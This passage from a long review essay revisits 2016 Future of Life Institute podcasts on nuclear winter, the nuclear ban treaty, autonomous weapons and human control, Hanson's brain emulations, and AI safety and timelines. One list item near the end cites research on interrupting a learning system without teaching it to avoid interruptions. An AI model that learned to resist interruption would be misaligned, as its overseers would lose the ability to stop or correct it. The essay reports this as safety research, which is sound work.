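The amount of smoke also depends on the targets. A country that strikes first mainly wants to destroy the other side's weapons, and many of those are far from any city. On the podcast, Toon scoffed at the idea that anyone would bomb a rural area. Three years later, in the Future of Life Institute's *Brian Toon on nuclear winter* (2019), he told Conn that Russia might explode 100 weapons over the missile silos near Fort Collins and Cheyenne, an area he described as mostly grassland with little fuel.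 In 2022, Robock answered this kind of objection by saying that many military targets are in cities, including more than a hundred in Moscow. Both points are reasonable, so the smoke from a first strike could vary enormously with the war plan.

The argument is also hard to reconcile with Perry's. If 100 small bombs on cities can cut harvests around the world, an arsenal of 300 to 1,000 much larger ones could still cause a climatic disaster. Robock suggested that the United States and Russia immediately cut their arsenals to 200 weapons each, but only as a first step towards eliminating them.

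### The quarrel with Thompson and Schneider

Conn asked Toon why the public had forgotten about nuclear winter. He partly blamed a 1986 article in *Foreign Affairs* by the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, who argued that the effect of a nuclear war would be more like autumn. Toon complained that no scientist had reviewed the article and that it relied on a run of about 20 days with a model that people would now find laughable. He said others then used the article to dismiss the whole problem.

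He was right about the short runs, but his own 1983 model was cruder in other ways. According to Robock and colleagues, it represented a single column of air over land and could not show how effects varied from place to place. Robock said in 2022 that Schneider had used a more sophisticated model. The 2007 paper also notes that Thompson and Schneider had made clear the effects on climate would be large, but that readers in policy circles took the phrase "nuclear autumn" as a refutation.

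Ross, a historian, writes that the major reviews of the 1980s softened the most extreme predictions of freezing but confirmed that a superpower war would cool the planet catastrophically, which is close to Toon's own summary. The outright opposition came mostly from scientists at Lawrence Livermore, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. Edward Teller, the best known of them, argued that too much was uncertain for anyone to know what would happen.

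### How much smoke would reach the stratosphere

When Conn questioned whether smoke would rise so high, Toon replied that "the only people that have been critical are Alan and I." Taken literally, that was untrue. Teller had been a critic, and a Swiss group had found in 2013 that up to a third of the smoke would fall out early, although its results were otherwise similar. Robock himself mentioned a new Swedish paper about browner smoke that absorbs less light. Toon was closer to the truth when he said that the Departments of Energy and Defense had not published a single open paper on the subject.

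The Energy Department soon did. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, simulated the fireballs, the spread of the fires and the rise of the smoke from the same 100 bombs. The fires produced about 3.7 million tons of soot, not far below the 5 million that Robock had assumed, but the vast majority stayed low enough for rain to remove it soon. The National Academies committee says that about 0.8 million tons entered the stratosphere in one of these simulations. The committee's rule of thumb for small wars is 0.27°C of cooling per million tons, so that amount would cool the world by roughly 0.2°C.

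When Reisner's team put 5 million tons of soot directly into the upper troposphere in their climate model, they got much the same result as Robock. So the two sides agree about what soot would do at that height. They disagree about the source of the soot and the kind of fire that would follow, as Hess explains in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020).

Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen answered in 2019 that the Los Alamos team had not produced a firestorm, a fire so intense that it draws in wind from every side, because the area it simulated had too little to burn. In reply, the Los Alamos team simulated a much denser fuel load. This produced a firestorm in their model, but they maintained that little soot would reach the stratosphere.

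A third group, mainly at Lawrence Livermore, varied the amount of fuel burned. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), Wagman and colleagues report that with 10 kilograms of burned fuel per square metre, the soot quickly washed out and the global climate did not change. With 160 kilograms per square metre and 100 simultaneous fires comparable to large historical firestorms, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface. The cooling lasted about 4 years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier work.

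Real fires partly support each side. In the Australian wildfires of 2019–2020, about a million tons of smoke reached the stratosphere, and sunlight lifted part of it from 14 to 30 kilometres, as Robock's model predicts for soot. But the National Academies note that most of the plume stayed below about 22 kilometres, probably because only 2.5 percent of it was black carbon. Nobody knows what the proportion would be in smoke from a burning city. The National Academies also note that the fire in Nagasaki covered only about a quarter of the area burned in Hiroshima, possibly because of hills, firebreaks and a lack of fuel. Toon's group had assumed that every bomb would burn as much as the Hiroshima one.

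Moisture has the opposite effect because water vapour condensing in a plume releases heat, which can push the smoke several kilometres higher. A simulation with dry air will therefore put the smoke too low.

Ross thinks institutional interests have shaped the dispute. In his view, the weapons laboratories benefit from a strategy that keeps a first strike possible, and self-assured destruction would undermine that strategy. He also says their scientists do not work with the university researchers. These are good reasons to want independent studies, but they do not show that the Los Alamos result is wrong. The Livermore paper also does not fit the pattern, since it found that cooling was possible. Robock's side has commitments too, as he told Conn that the only way forward was to get rid of the weapons.

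The National Academies committee did no modelling of its own and mostly avoided choosing between the camps. It judged that the climate system was relatively well understood, but that fires and their emissions were understood much less well. It also thought that a country at war would probably use around half its arsenal, whereas Toon had told Conn that it was human nature to use every weapon. The committee recommended that several groups run their models on the same scenarios, as climate scientists already do for global warming.

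That would help most with the fires. The climate modeling for the large war has already had one such check. Joshua Coupe repeated the 150-million-ton case with a newer model and told Eos, an earth-science magazine, that the cooling approached 10°C, somewhat more than the 2007 result. Robock conceded in 2022 that "the fundamental question is still how much smoke." A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war. China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote for the study, and the United States abstained.

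### The ban treaty and the arsenals since 2016

Robock said on the podcast that the UN General Assembly was about to vote on starting talks, and predicted that "there's going to be a ban on nuclear weapons next year." His prediction came true on 7 July 2017, when 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids its members to develop, possess, use or threaten to use such weapons. It came into force in January 2021. Robock said the UN process was partly a result of his and Toon's work, and Ross agrees that the prospect of a climate disaster was an important reason why states signed.

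No nuclear-armed state or NATO member has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons. The Netherlands was the only NATO country to take part in the final vote, and it voted against the treaty. Because a treaty binds only the states that join it, the ban has not removed any warheads from the nine nuclear-armed countries. Its supporters hope it will work through stigma, as Perry hoped divestment would.

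Robock had called the ban a first step towards smaller arsenals. The world total has fallen from the 15,700 Perry cited to roughly 12,000 in 2026, but mainly because the United States and Russia have been dismantling warheads they had already retired.

Robock told Conn that New START, the treaty that limited the two largest arsenals, would bring each side down to about 2,000 weapons. The limit was 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, not counting those in storage. In 2019 Toon estimated that each country had about 4,000 warheads it could put on long-range missiles. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, after the one extension its terms allowed.

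## The episodes on autonomous weapons, brain emulation and the year in review

In 2016, governments had no treaty on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a further human decision, and had not agreed on what the term covered. Conn interviewed two people working on the problem in the November episode. Heather Roff, a researcher at Arizona State University and Oxford, had collected data on what existing weapons can do by themselves. Peter Asaro, a philosopher at The New School in New York and a spokesperson for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, studied who is responsible when a machine kills the wrong people. Roff agreed with him on nearly everything, so nobody in the episode argued for such weapons.

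### Roff's database

In the Future of Life Institute transcript, Roff says that diplomats kept discussing the same two or three weapons, as if there were nothing else to worry about. In 2015 the International Committee of the Red Cross asked for better data, and she set out to see what she could find in public sources. Her database covered about 250 systems. Most were already in service, and she marked the ones still in development. The systems came from the main manufacturers in the five largest arms-exporting countries: Russia, China, the United States, France and Germany.

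Roff coded each system on about 20 variables, such as whether it navigates by GPS, whether it recognises targets automatically and when it entered service. She then weighted the variables and combined them into three indices:

- Self-mobility is how well a system moves around by itself.
- Self-direction is how well it can reach a location and find a target once somebody has given it an order.
- Self-determination is how far it can plan and change its own goals.

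A homing missile would presumably score high on self-direction and close to zero on self-determination, which is why Roff objected to treating autonomy as a yes-or-no property. Many of the weapons are decades old, and their makers have upgraded them part by part. She wanted to compare what armies had in 1967 with what they have now, and then ask what would be new about an autonomous weapon.

Choosing only the five largest exporters left out Israel, whose Harpy drone looks for radars rather than people. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, told Conn in the Future of Life Institute's *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate* (2018) that the Harpy was one of the few existing weapons that could search a wide area and attack without human approval.

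### Tasks instead of loops

Conn asked about the idea, common in the news, that a human should always stay "in the loop". Roff called this "a really unhelpful heuristic". She cited what Britain's Ministry of Defence calls the "empty hangar problem", that nobody is going to look into a hangar and find that the aeroplane has decided to go to war. People will always decide to use these weapons, so the phrase means little until somebody says how big the loop is. It could be as short as the time between pulling a trigger and the bullet landing, or as long as NATO's whole targeting process, in which many people set goals, vet targets and choose weapons. A missile that selects its own target at the end of that process still has many humans in the larger loop.

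Roff preferred to ask what task the commander is handing over, how wide its scope is, and how much the commander knows and controls before releasing the weapon. The more time and distance between the commander's decision and the strike, the more the situation on the ground can change. In his 2018 interview, Scharre gave the example of a missile that searches for one minute within a kilometre of a tank somebody has already seen. That person has chosen the target, but nobody has if the missile searches for eight hours over 1,000 kilometres. Scharre did not know where to draw the line between these cases, and he thought the answer would differ for tanks in a city and ships on the open sea.

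### Who is responsible for a mistake

Asaro's basic objection was moral. He thought nobody could justify giving a machine the authority to kill, because it is not a moral or legal agent in the way a person is. He also described a legal "accountability gap". A war crime conviction generally requires proof of intent. If a weapon destroys a hospital that neither its commander nor its designers meant to attack, nobody had that intent, and punishing the machine achieves nothing. States could adopt strict liability, which would make whoever deployed the weapon responsible for everything it does. But Asaro said that in practice we do not hold people responsible for events they did not anticipate. Roff added that the law of war has no doctrine of negligence, and that even recklessness is sometimes not enough.

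Civil law does not hold weapons manufacturers accountable either. If a self-driving car runs somebody over, the victim can sue the manufacturer, which then has a reason to make its cars safer. International law gives the victims of a bomb no way to sue the company that made it, so the company will improve its product only if the armies that buy it insist.

Much of this is already true of ordinary weapons. Asaro said that conventional munitions fail in many ways, and the victims of a stray missile have no better claim against its maker. The gap is widest when nobody expected the failure, and it does not clearly protect a commander who releases a weapon into a crowded city knowing that it cannot tell soldiers from civilians.

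Asaro expected worse because of scale. He mentioned an American test in the 1980s in which a Harpoon missile locked onto a merchant ship, and an automatic gun in South Africa that shot people watching a test in the "early 2000s". The South African case was probably an accident in October 2007, when an anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers during an exercise. He feared that such failures could become major atrocities with a large fleet of autonomous weapons, and that a government could also commit atrocities deliberately and blame the robots.

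Roff was more concerned about networks of machines, because linked machines may interact in ways their testers never simulated, while a single machine that cannot reload can do only limited harm. She also expected some commanders to trust a weapon to do things it cannot do.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners' main proposal for addressing these problems is meaningful human control, a requirement that a person understand, decide on and take responsibility for each attack. Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase, and Roff had helped the group work out what it means.

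She described it as three concentric circles. Before a war, states train soldiers, check that new weapons are legal and set up chains of command. During the fighting, commanders follow the laws of armed conflict and their own rules of engagement, and they are responsible for what they order. After the war, tribunals like the one at Nuremberg can punish the guilty.

Autonomous weapons cause problems mainly during the fighting, because the law gives a commander duties in each attack. Under one of these, proportionality, she must judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. If a weapon goes from one attack to the next without checking with her, it is in effect making that judgement. Roff considered this illegal and immoral. She also thought it conceptually impossible, because a person cannot pass a moral obligation to something that is not a moral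 agent.

Asaro defined each word of "meaningful human control." "Control" means a human can call the weapon off. "Meaningful" means this person knows where the weapon is and what is happening there, and has a reason to attack besides a machine having proposed the target. He did not want somebody sitting in a room pressing a button whenever a light comes on. The person has to be "human" because humans can think about whether an attack is justified.

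He thought this approach "cuts through a lot of the confusion really quickly", since diplomats would no longer have to define autonomy. That was too hopeful. Roff's version depends on what counts as one attack. She said it could be more than a single bullet and left states to decide. A state that treated a week-long operation as one attack could let a weapon choose every target in it. Asaro's version is too strict if taken literally, because nobody can call off an artillery shell once it has been fired. Scharre had met the same difficulty when he helped write Pentagon guidance for weapons developers. He told Conn it was hard to turn "humans should decide the targets" into a limit on how long a weapon may loiter or how wide an area its sensors may cover.

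### Ten years of talks at the United Nations

The diplomacy takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. By the time of the podcast, the treaty's members had held three informal meetings of experts on autonomous weapons. Asaro hoped that their December 2016 conference would approve three weeks of formal expert meetings as a step toward negotiating a new treaty.

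According to the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016), the conference set up a group of government experts, gave it ten days in 2017 and asked it for a report. Two weeks later, in the year-end episode, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016* (2016), FLI's president Max Tegmark incorrectly said that the United Nations had decided to "start negotiations on the possibility of banning lethal autonomous weapons". Richard Mallah, FLI's director of AI projects, was more accurate in the same episode when he said that the UN would take up the issue "formally next year".

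Tegmark had some reason for optimism because earlier expert groups had led to binding protocols, as Article 36's *States to start formal talks on killer robots in 2017* pointed out. Just Security's *CCW Review Conference* described regulation as still unlikely, and so far that forecast has been more accurate.

The expert group was still at work in 2026. A UN transcript from that September, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records the group's chair presenting a report that members had adopted by consensus after 30 days of meetings over three years. The report describes the weapons and covers human judgement and control, risk reduction, and accountability, much the same subjects Roff and Asaro discussed. It leaves open whether any of this should become binding law. Austria complained that a few delegations had pushed through fundamental changes at the last minute,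 including the deletion of important paragraphs.

Russia's delegate made a case that was missing from the podcast, arguing that existing law already covers these weapons, that they could have large humanitarian advantages, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The claim about humanitarian advantages is worth testing, because a more accurate weapon could spare civilians. But letting each state choose would make the requirement for human control nearly meaningless, since a government could decide that the person with the button in Asaro's example was enough.

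The convention's members met for their review conference in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed that they start negotiating rules. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states that support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons. But the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text grew weaker during the last night. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wanted a treaty. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still called for members to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

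The members now have until 2028 to work out an agreement and have not committed to making it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a "significant achievement". Tegmark, who had announced the start of negotiations ten years earlier, complained that states thought it "sufficient to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". The ICRC (2026) also regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

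Armies have begun using autonomous weapons before diplomats have agreed on rules for them. In August, the ICRC called the weapons "already a reality" in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) and described their use as widespread. Activists quoted by ABC News said drones able to choose and strike targets had appeared in only a few places. The two accounts may differ partly because the ICRC counts any weapon that selects a target and applies force to it without human intervention, which includes some older air defences.

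### Robin Hanson's emulated workers

In September Conn interviewed Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, about a future in which machines replace nearly all human workers. They discussed his book *The Age of Em*, the evolution of humanity and the research for his next book. Conn published a review with the interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Robin Hanson on The Age of Em* (2016).

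"Em" is Hanson's word for a brain emulation, a working copy of a particular human brain that is made from a scan and runs on a computer. Hanson expects the copy to think and feel as the person did. It needs no food and does not age, and its owner can copy it again.

To see why this would be so bad for human wages, suppose a lawyer charges $100 an hour, and a computer that runs an em of her costs $10 an hour. A firm with the scan can run any number of copies, and each is profitable as long as it earns more than $10 an hour. Firms will add copies until competition brings the price of legal work down to about $10 an hour, which is too little for a human lawyer to live on. The ems themselves earn barely enough to pay for their hardware. Conn describes their lives as "subsistence lifestyles made glamorous by virtual reality."

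Ems could also run faster than people. Hanson expects most of them to live through a thousand years in two calendar years. At that rate, 500 times human speed, an em would experience a year in about 17.5 hours.

Hanson reached this picture by extending current economic and technical trends. He called it a "no-action baseline", a description of what is likely if nobody intervenes. Others can use it to decide what to change. Conn thought reviewers had spent too much time on whether the details were likely, and she wanted to ask, "Is this the future that we want?"

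Conn was inclined to think that people would come to like the world of ems. She noted that much of what Aldous Huxley warned about in the 1930s has become ordinary, and that most people today would still choose the present over his time. This is weak reassurance, because most of those who approved of the new world would be ems. The humans they had displaced might disagree, and would be easy to outvote. Conn also wrote that ems would take over only if humans chose the transition, but in Hanson's account people who refuse it end up marginalized. Under that pressure, a person could decide to be scanned while wishing that nobody had invented the scanner. A forecast like Hanson's helps readers spot such a trap early, even if they doubt his details.

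Nobody is close to emulating a person in 2026. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 139,000 neurons, and other researchers have built simplified simulations from it. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram leaves out much of what an emulation would need, such as how each connection changes with learning. Artificial intelligence has advanced much faster, so the first cheap workers that a firm can copy at will are more likely to be trained programs than scanned people. Hanson's argument about wages would apply to them almost unchanged.

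### FLI's review of its own year

For the December episode, Conn interviewed seven of FLI's founders and staff over a couple of weeks and joined the clips with short introductions. The speakers describe what pleased them in 2016 and what they hope for in 2017, but they never respond to one another. This format suits a progress report, but it meant that nobody had a chance to correct Tegmark about the UN. Conn ends by thanking 25 organisations, including the employers of Baum and Wright, her guests from earlier in the year.

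Tegmark opened by arguing for planning ahead. People invented fire, made mistakes and then invented the fire extinguisher, but he thought learning from mistakes was a terrible idea with nuclear weapons or advanced AI. This is compatible with Amodei's trial-and-error approach to safety research, as long as the errors happen in systems too weak to do much damage.

Most of the others were pleased that AI safety was becoming mainstream. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and FLI co-founder, recalled that at the institute's first conference, a couple of years earlier, the few people interested in the subject were hardly talking to each other. He said he now could not keep up with all the papers. Mallah pointed to work from DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI, and to White House reports that did not dismiss concerns about superintelligence later in the century.

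Victoria Krakovna, another co-founder, had just joined DeepMind to work on safety. Besides the "Concrete Problems" agenda, she picked out three papers:

- Stuart Russell's laboratory wrote about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries to serve a person's goals without being told what they are, and so has a reason to learn from what the person does.
- DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute studied how to interrupt a learning system without teaching it to avoid interruptions.
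- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute worked on logical inductors, which assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anybody has proved them.

FLI's grants had helped to pay for this work, so Krakovna was partly praising her own institute's choices.

She argued that research teams should attack the problem from different angles and start from different assumptions, in the hope that some of them have made the right one. What happened to the papers on her list later supported her argument. None of the three papers' methods became standard for training commercial models, whereas the human-feedback method that Amodei and Christiano helped to publish the next year did. Even a well-informed researcher could not predict which method would succeed. The weakness of her strategy is that somebody still has to find out which assumption was right before it matters.

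Meia Chita-Tegmark, a psychologist and co-founder, was more interested in how AI would affect people. She remembered a conference at which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman silenced the audience by asking whether human-level AI would make them happy. Conn had asked a similar question about ems.

Tegmark thought the greatest threat of 2017 was an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia. He took comfort that Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin both seemed eager to get along. If they made serious progress on cutting their arsenals, he said, 2017 would be the best year in a long time when it came to nuclear weapons. They signed no agreement to cut them that year, and the last treaty limiting the two arsenals has since expired.

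### The AI timelines of 2016

Aguirre wanted better forecasts so that FLI could decide how to divide its effort. If human-level AI were infinitely far off, the institute could focus more on nuclear weapons, climate and biotechnology. If it were eight years away, he said, "we should be freaking out right now." Most people seemed to expect it in thirty or fifty years, which he found comfortable but not very long. He thought robots able to take over most industrial jobs might be five or fifteen years away, and probably not fifty. According to the FLI page for the August episode, more advanced AI could start to appear in 10 to 30 years.

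Two forecasts from 2026 show how widely current opinion varies. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports the views of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November.

| Who | Milestone | Date |
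|---|---|---|
| FLI's August 2016 page | More advanced AI starts to appear | 2026 to 2046 |
| Most people, according to Aguirre | Human-level AI | 2046 or 2066 |
| Aguirre's example of cause for alarm | Human-level AI | 2024 |
| Aguirre | Robots can take over most industrial jobs | 2021 or 2031 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, if this happens this century | 2047 (median superforecaster), 2050 (median expert) |
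| AI Futures Project | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down |
| AI Futures Project | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65 percent chance before 2028 |

FLI's August forecast was, if anything, too slow. On the same page, FLI explained narrow AI by saying that the phone assistant Siri could not write a book and DeepMind's Go program could not play Monopoly or research cancer. General-purpose language models could attempt all of these well before 2026. Aguirre's five-year forecast for industrial robots did not come true in time, and the date for his fifteen-year forecast has not yet arrived.

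Human-level AI did not arrive by 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute panel's date of 2047 is 31 years after the episode, close to the thirty years that Aguirre reported. The AI Futures Project's forecast is about two decades earlier. Different milestones explain only part of that gap. Replacing the best AI researchers is narrower than beating professionals in every office job, so it could come earlier. But beating top experts at virtually all tasks is about as hard as the panel's milestone, and the AI Futures Project gives it roughly even odds before 2028.

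The panel answered in April and May, before METR published its November estimate that public models could finish, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The figure was about one hour in March 2025. These are largely software tasks with answers that a computer can check, and many office jobs are messier, but the trend is still a good reason to think the panel's dates are too late. Eight years from now is 2034, so even a much delayed version of the AI Futures Project's forecast would fall within the period that Aguirre said should cause alarm.
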